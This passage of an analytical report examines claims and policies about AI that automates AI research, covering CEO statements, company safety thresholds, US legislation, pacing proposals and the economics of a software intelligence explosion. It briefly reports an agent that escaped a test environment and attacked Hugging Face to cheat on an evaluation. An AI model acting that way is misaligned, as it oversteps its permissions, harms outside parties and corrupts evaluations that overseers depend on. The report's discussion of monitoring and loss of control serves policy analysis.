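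A year later, in June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He said that the tools OpenAI had already built would help its researchers make better ones, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he was talking about researchers using AI. That is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, which may explain how Altman could say it was under way after earlier saying that OpenAI was not pursuing it.

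His evidence was that scientists had told OpenAI they were two or three times as productive as before. The scientists were judging their own productivity, and he did not say how many of them worked on AI. He then asked readers to consider what would happen if AI could do ten years of research in one year, or in one month, but he did not connect the reported gain to a speedup of that size. A larva normally grows into an adult, so by using that metaphor Altman assumed that the process would continue when he needed to show that it would.

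In 2015 Altman had worried about a sudden vertical rise in AI progress, but now he expected "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. He thought people would get used to each new ability and that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

### Zuckerberg's glimpses

On July 30, 2025, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote, without giving an example, that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" over the previous few months. He called the improvement slow but "undeniable" and said superintelligence was now in sight.

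Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that teams at the company had adapted its language model Llama 4 to build agents that could help improve the Facebook algorithm. He called this "fairly profound" but said it was happening "in low volume", and he doubted that it had added much to the quarter's earnings.

A better Facebook algorithm keeps people on Facebook for longer, but it does not make Llama 4 or its successor better at improving algorithms, so the example does not complete even one cycle of recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg may have had other examples that he did not share. His statement to analysts was more informative than the one in the letter. He described self-improvement as an aim, and said it was a very important area of research because a system meant to be smarter than people cannot learn only from people.

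Two other examples from 2025 came closer. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced by Google DeepMind in May that looks for better algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on. At the launch of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the new model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because an earlier model had helped to produce its training data. In both cases AI contributed to a later AI model, but this does not show that the later model was better at contributing to the next one.

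### OpenAI sets two dates

In October 2025, OpenAI made the most specific commitment of any company. The Decoder reports that Pachocki presented a plan to build an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and, by March 2028, a fully autonomous AI researcher that would run whole projects. The Information wrote that an AI able to do research on improving itself had long been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, but a public deadline was new.

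Altman told viewers of a livestream that OpenAI wanted to have "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said he preferred this goal to AGI because the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he had called the 2026 date "plausible", but he also wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal".

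A target with a date is more useful to outsiders than an announcement that takeoff has started, because the company can miss the target. How useful the target is depends on who decides what counts as an intern.

### Foothills and singularities

AI company leaders' language became much stronger in 2026, starting with Musk. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported on January 7 that he had told a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to the point of no return around a black hole. He said that AI was growing exponentially thanks to better algorithms, chips and data, which describes fast progress but not necessarily the automation of AI research. He was more specific in March, when he said that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to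 improve autonomously?* (2026).

Amodei and Hassabis discussed the same loop in more detail at a World Economic Forum event in Davos that January. Amodei said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and that the question then would be how fast the loop would close. He said AI could not easily speed up chip manufacturing or model training. Still, he guessed that progress would be faster than people imagine, and he found it hard to see how it could take longer than a few years.

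Hassabis was less sure. He said all the companies were working on a self-improvement loop, but that it "remains to be seen" whether the loop can run without a human. He said code and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answer, whereas testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. He also thought models might still lack one or two things, above all the ability to come up with a good question or hypothesis. He gave a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

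In May, Demis Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". His later explanations were much milder. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he used the word for "the era that we're in", in which agents were starting to work and AI was speeding up some areas of science and mathematics. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he described what was happening inside the companies as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive but the systems were not yet improving on their own. He still expected AGI in about 2030, or possibly 2029.

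Hassabis also admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative". He chose them because he thought governments and economists were not taking AI seriously enough. If so, the singularity remark is better evidence of his concern than of AI's progress.

Altman went further that July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk agreed with Altman on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, was unconvinced. Jackson said the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. In his view, a singularity would require AI that sets its own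 goals and can sustain itself.

Neither side was talking about AI research. Breaking out of a test environment shows skill at hacking and a lack of restraint, but does not make the next model better. Altman's gradual version of the singularity is also hard to test, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, because he can count every new ability as another sign that it has arrived.

### Did OpenAI build its intern?

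On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its first target, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines such an intern as one that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result itself. Much of the evidence was about how heavily OpenAI's staff used AI agents, which shows that they found the agents worth using but not how good the research was.

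OpenAI compared agents' results with known outcomes and found that the agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But in more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

By that definition OpenAI probably did meet its target, since interns need supervision too. But the definition is modest, because an agent that needs help with most of the day-long tasks it completes successfully is much less capable than one that can run a project by itself. The 2028 target may also have become easier. The Decoder had described the AI researcher as fully autonomous, while OpenAI now described one that "can work under human supervision". The company repeated the March 2028 date and reported strong progress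 towards it.

OpenAI was more hesitant about the goal than Altman had been in 2025. It wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research did not make a rapid version "an outcome we should pursue". Anthropic published its own figures later that month, and ABC News found that the leading companies still defined recursive self-improvement differently. Some counted any contribution by AI to a better model, while others counted only a process that runs without people.

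### Companies founded to close the loop

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several other top researchers to start Discovery Loop. The company wants to speed up and eventually automate machine learning research and scientific discovery. It plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures. Google provides money and computing power, and Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding.

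Another start-up, Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Established companies are recruiting for the same work. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead research on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. At about the same time, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and concentrate on the future of AGI.

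Discovery Loop's plan fits even the narrow definition of recursive self-improvement, because the system would work on its own design. If a better architecture also made it a better researcher, the cycle would be complete. So far this is an aim, and the investment shows only that experienced people think it has a reasonable chance. They don't need to think success is likely, since one enormous success can pay for many failures.

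### Is it a sales pitch?

Many people suspect that AI company leaders talk about automating AI research to raise money. The suspicion is strongest for a company like OpenAI, which took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion. A year later it planned to spend $1.4 trillion on compute, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI could not easily raise its prices, because competitors sold similar models, and it could not cut research without falling behind them. Spending on that scale makes sense only if future research leads to something far more profitable than chatbot subscriptions, and an AI that does AI research is the obvious candidate. Whether or not such an AI is coming, a company in this position has to persuade investors that it is.

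Meta needed less outside money, having made a profit of $18.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, which ended a month before Zuckerberg's letter. But it planned capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for 2025 and a similarly large increase in 2026. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors she did not expect generative AI to contribute much revenue in either year. Zuckerberg therefore had to give shareholders a reason to be patient. He was also hiring, and researchers who can work anywhere may prefer a company that says superintelligence is in sight.

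The timing of these statements alone proves little. Meta's shares rose 10% on the day of the letter, but Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) attributes the rise to earnings. Musk declared the singularity just as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, but the investors had already committed by then. Musk's record of predictions is a better reason for doubt. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that in 2024 he expected AGI by 2025, and that when that year ended without it he moved the date to 2026. The site also links his latest claims to Tesla's falling sales and earnings.

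The most common reply is that a company trying to sell a product would not keep telling people how dangerous it is. Amodei warned of AI's dangers in an essay in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warnings about biological attacks with millions of casualties and about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He also named AI companies as a risk, and called this "somewhat awkward" for someone who runs one. In June, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" among the companies and asked for "smart regulation".

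Pachocki's warning came the same day as OpenAI's announcement about the intern. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted outside auditors and governments to enforce safety rules. Yet Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, which isn't quite right because a defender may need a better model than the attacker has. But every company can use the same reason to go faster, and each new model gives the others another reason to do so.

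Warnings can also help a business, because an AI system that might endanger the world must be powerful. This is presumably why some people dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt. The export controls that Amodei wanted would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although he denied that they were a way to avoid competition. Restraint is harder to explain as advertising when it hurts the company. After the attack, OpenAI paused one important kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it tightened the rules for its new Astra models in August, their share of the computing power for this kind of training fell sharply, but within a week other models had taken up about 85% of the freed computing power.

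A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to give little weight to assertions without evidence, such as Zuckerberg's "undeniable" improvement, and to look instead for results that others can check. Fundraising also can't explain where the idea came from, because Good had nothing to sell in 1965 and Altman was already writing about it when OpenAI had no products. The statements also contain many qualifications, which would be odd in pure sales talk. Amodei expected a smaller effect than people imagine, Hassabis called the present stage "soft", and Altman said OpenAI might totally fail.

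People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Nvidia's interests are as good a reason to discount Huang's reassurances as Anthropic's are to discount Amodei's warnings. Nvidia earns more if people expect AI to become very capable, but loses sales if governments decide AI is dangerous enough to restrict. In his essay on export controls, Amodei had called for a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that was still legal to export.

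## What did governments and safety policies take up?

The best-known sign that these ideas had reached the top of a government is a remark by JD Vance, the US vice president. He made it in May 2025 in a *New York Times* podcast interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), which was mostly about religion and politics but also covered AI.

### What Vance said

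While listing his worries about AI, such as a world without cybersecurity, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He said he had not listened to that episode, and Douthat told him that anyone who had read the paper "got the gist".

Neither Vance nor Douthat named the paper or its author. The guest was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, because Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, had questioned him about superintelligence six days before the Vance interview came out. Kokotajlo's best-known work, AI 2027, had appeared in April. People who say Vance read AI 2027 are very probably right, but they are inferring the title.

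Douthat then asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered, "I don't know. That's a good question," in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI #117*. Vance called the situation an arms race and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China did not pause, he feared, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The blogger concluded that Vance was taking the problem seriously and seemed open to a pause that China joined. That is a generous reading, since Vance brought up China as a reason for doubt and did not propose asking for its agreement, but he did not dismiss a pause either. AI 2027 could have given him reasons both for and against a pause, because it warns about losing control of AI and spends much of its length on a race with China.

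Elsewhere in the interview, Vance did not seem to expect an intelligence explosion. He predicted "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy. He compared AI to the cash machine, after which banks employed more tellers than before, and thought truck drivers would get more sleep and higher wages. He worried more about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people. He said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and hoped the Church would.

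Vance himself said he was a reader, but the evidence about others is thinner. The same blogger names Ivanka Trump as a reader of "Situational Awareness", but she held no government office by then. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read AI 2027, but that figure doesn't show how many of them work in government. Even a confirmed reader may not have changed any policy. Evidence of influence would be an official explaining a decision by citing the text, or taking a different position after reading it. Vance did neither in the interview.

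### Official language, from a list of tests to a new name

The National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2024, contains an early official version of the idea. In it, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The testers were to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Transformer mentions the memorandum as an example of official concern about AI that builds AI, though this was only one of the risks the memorandum listed.

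In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The commission described AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine than to what most people mean by AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project of this kind five months earlier, but the dates alone don't show that he gave the commission the idea. The Manhattan Project was already a common comparison, and a commission set up to watch China had its own reasons to want a race.

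Campaigners used the older vocabulary. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on AI that might escape human control, including systems that can improve themselves. To suit its audience, it presented recursive self-improvement as a threat to the power of the presidency. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July as *Winning the Race*, did not address AGI or superintelligence, an omission that Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) complained about.

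Some members of Congress were more interested. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI and leave the world to deal with an independent superintelligence. Her question was more about what such a system might do than how quickly automated research could produce it.

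In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the year's clearest official statement about takeoff when he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that believers in a rapid takeoff had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the best models were about equally good and kept overtaking one another. This was fair evidence, at least up to that point, against Yudkowsky's picture of one system racing ahead, but it was hardly evidence against AI 2027, in which the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind and takeoff begins in 2027.

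A year later, on September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the term was adopted before it was defined. Since then, "super intelligence" in a federal document may refer to an ordinary chatbot, so readers can no longer infer what officials believe from how often they use the term.

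On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much of its research it may hand over to AI. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

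### How companies turned the idea into thresholds

AI companies defined the idea more precisely than governments did. Since 2023, several of them have published safety policies that name a dangerous ability and state what the company will do once a model has it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, warned of a model that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", as Transformer reports. This is the same argument Good made. To apply it in a safety policy, a company has to decide what to measure.

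The table compares the May 2025 and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The security levels come from a five-level scale by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Level 3 is meant to keep out organized criminals, and level 4 is meant to stop most attacks by states.

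| Policy | What crosses the threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, lower threshold | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Stronger security and a written case that the company has identified and reduced the risks of misalignment |
| OpenAI 2025, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
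| OpenAI 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 2025, "acceleration" | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A safety review and security at about level 3 |
| Google DeepMind 2025, "automation" | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A safety review and security at about level 4 |
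| Anthropic 2026 | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of AI | Risk reports with outside review, close monitoring of AI development and ambitious security projects |

Security appears in nearly every row because a thief who copied an automated researcher could start the same process elsewhere, as Aschenbrenner feared.

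These companies use two kinds of definition. One is based on whether AI could do the researchers' jobs, which a company can test before anything drastic happens. The other is based on whether progress has actually sped up. This is closer to what people fear, but a company may only be sure of it after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with this by counting an expected doubling of the rate of progress as well as an observed one. The doubling must be relative to the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration, which distinguishes a self-reinforcing loop from a tool that is only useful.

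Anthropic's example shows how demanding a doubling is:

1. In a normal year, suppose that computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they bring a ninefold gain.
2. At double the pace, one year brings two years' worth of progress, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain.
3. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. People alone would need three years for that.

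Anthropic's threshold corresponds to a progress multiplier of 3 in AI 2027, which the fictional OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold of five times the 2024 pace needs a multiplier of about 9, which OpenBrain reaches around June, about five months later. In that story, Anthropic's threshold is crossed at the start of the intelligence explosion and mostly requires disclosure and precautions. OpenAI's requires a halt, but is not crossed until the middle of the explosion. A halt that late might not help much if an AI system was by then doing most of the research and had goals of its own.

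The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Under the code, providers of the most powerful models must assess the risk of losing control over them. The code lists self-improvement and AI that creates or improves other AI as possible sources of that risk, but sets no threshold for automated research. Each company defines its own risk levels in advance and may not go ahead with a model unless it finds the risk acceptable. A company can therefore reuse the definitions from its own policy, but it must justify its judgement to a regulator.

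### Promises that depend on competitors

The company policies are weak in that each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further and changed the purpose of its policy in February 2026.

In 2024 Anthropic had described its core commitment as not training or deploying models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the industry recommendations are much stricter. They say a company whose AI can automate research should be able to show that even top state-backed attackers could not steal its model, and that no insider, including its chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. The company should also treat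 its safety evidence with suspicion, because the AI may have helped to produce it and could have manipulated it. Anthropic recommends all this but does not promise to do it alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

It does promise to delay development as needed, but only if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one too. That evidence would be hard to find, since several companies are openly trying to automate their research.

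GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff expected some people to be upset but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments. The earlier promise was therefore weaker than it sounded.

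Nine months later, on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing, made in preparation for selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, the testing organization METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

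A company is legally accountable for what it tells investors in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, but it is still a forecast. Anthropic had not declared that AI could replace its researchers, and a company may have reasons to make such a declaration early or late. A company that declares early looks cautious and also signals to investors that progress is fast.

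The declaration has some practical consequences. Under the July policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. If it publishes a risk report on such a model with important parts blacked out, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see nearly everything and comment publicly. But crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop development, because its promise to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

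### Pacing the frontier

If no company wants to slow down alone, the alternative is to make all of them slow down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because they asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, people who disagree about the danger can support the request more easily.

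Dario Amodei took up the phrase in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he followed this in November with five principles for a law:

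- companies have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies;
- evaluators work inside the companies;
- speed limits prevent "full recursive self-improvement";
- the government can control the pace at the frontier and block risky training.

The speed limit would require a company that had built a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would slow the loop directly, because each new generation would start late however fast the AI worked. In AI 2027, three successive models, Agent-2 to Agent-4, take over the research. A wait before each of them would have added at most six to nine months to the story, and probably less, since the older model could have kept working in the meantime. Evaluators could have used that time to examine Agent-4 before it was in charge of anything. Altman had suggested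 a similar check in 2015.

Amodei's position had changed considerably since his 2024 footnote, and he now wanted a law against full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely if they took enough time.

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. That wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he wants the law to require. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues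 during the delay, so little time is lost. A pause in training large models therefore does little to slow an intelligence explosion unless it also covers the research that AI does in the meantime.

In its March 2025 submission, the Future of Life Institute wrote about future systems that might be capable of recursive self-improvement. It later called for pressure on AI companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

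### Who would benefit from a slowdown?

Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Others had raised the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk welcomed the September essay, and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticizes Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution. On the right, The Patriot Post also asked who stood to benefit most from the rules, in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026).

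Of these critics, Sacks objects to the rules, while Karpf and Noah object mainly to letting the companies write them. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a law that slowed every company equally would help whoever was ahead when it took effect, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But a waiting period for much stronger models would most restrict the company with the strongest model, and a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The conflict of interest is a good reason for Congress to draft the details itself, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

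### The bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law. According to Transformer's survey of them that day, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how much they would do about the pace of development:

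- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from actions their models take unintentionally.

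Requiring approval before release addresses many dangers but would do little about automated research, because a company can use a model to build its successor without ever selling it to the public, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Only the SAFE AI Act deals with growth in capabilities itself, and its inspectors would be able to see what happens before a release.

The White House's proposed legislative framework, by contrast, would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

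Any speed limit also needs officials who can tell how fast AI research is moving. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. It also wants the center to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for its automated AI researcher.

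## Would AI that does AI research set off runaway progress?

The speed limits that Amodei and the SAFE AI Act propose matter most if AI that does AI research can keep speeding up its own progress. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. AI can do the work of AI researchers.
2. A company can run a very large number of copies at once.
3. More research effort makes AI improve faster.
4. The gains outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas, so each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs.

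The first three premises are enough for a large speedup, but the speedup feeds on itself only if the fourth is also true. Even if AI did all of the research, good ideas could become scarce faster than the AI workforce grew. Full automation of AI research is therefore not sufficient for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI improves faster and faster without any more people or chips, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, notes that some people treat it as sufficient.

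Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the first premise could become true within a few years. If recent trends continue, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

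For the second premise, they estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would take no more computing power to run than today's models. If it needed 5,000 times as many tokens to do the same work, the 20 million would shrink to 4,000, and AI companies already employ thousands of researchers.

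Chan and colleagues defend the third premise by arguing from the reverse case, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but losing nine-tenths of a team may slow progress much more than a tenfold increase would speed it up. How much the extra researchers help depends on what else they need, above all chips.

### A model with a fixed stock of chips

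In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine the fourth premise. They imagine that the stock of chips stops growing as soon as AI can do all AI research. All further progress must then come from software, which includes training methods, model designs, data and the programs that let a model use tools. If progress keeps accelerating anyway, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In reality, companies would keep buying chips, which would make an explosion more likely. But chip factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

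Their simplest example measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

- **Fizzle.** Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress keeps slowing down.
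- **Explosion.** Each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers. The first takes two months, the second one and a half and the third a little over one. Even an endless series of doublings would be over in eight months.

Ideas get harder to find whether or not progress runs away. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

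Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, doubles once. They also count new abilities, treating a gain as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. The pace of progress follows from r in three steps:

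1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of total research, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who get through the work twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

At r = 2, that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and an unlimited number of doublings fits into about 41 months. The table shows how much the results vary with r when the first doubling takes a year.

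| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

The starting pace matters too, because progress that eventually fizzles could still look much like an explosion for most of the first year. For illustration, Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling after full automation takes only a month, since millions of new AI researchers have just started work. At r = 2, the whole series of doublings takes less than three and a half months. Even at r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in ten months before progress slows much further. They consider this roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress in 2025, when companies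 were also adding chips.

Physical limits would stop the series long before it became infinite. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to travel through the chips. r falls towards zero near those limits. The explosion would end when r dropped below 1, and progress would then slow down. How far AI improves depends on how much room for improvement is left when it takes over the research.

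Training can probably become much more efficient. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls a further efficiency gain of 25 orders of magnitude impossible, because a company could then train GPT-4 with fewer than ten calculations, but he sees no such obstacle to a gain of five. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which by common estimates performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. The largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 100 times as many, and training the first fully automated researchers will probably take even more. If those estimates are about right, training could become at least 100 times more efficient just by matching the efficiency of human learning.

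### How large is r?

In Aschenbrenner's rough calculation, a tenfold increase in research effort brought a 100-fold gain in efficiency. Since 100 is ten squared, each doubling of effort went with two doublings of efficiency, which implies that r is 2. Strictly, r depends on all past research, not the current number of researchers, but the two grow at the same rate if growth has been steady for long enough.

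Headcount is a rough measure of effort. Aschenbrenner wrote that even the tenfold increase was unclear once he allowed for researcher quality. A company also uses ideas from competitors and universities, whose staff do not appear in its headcount. If effort actually grew 30-fold, r was about 1.35, and if it grew 100-fold, r was only 1.

Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers:

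| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
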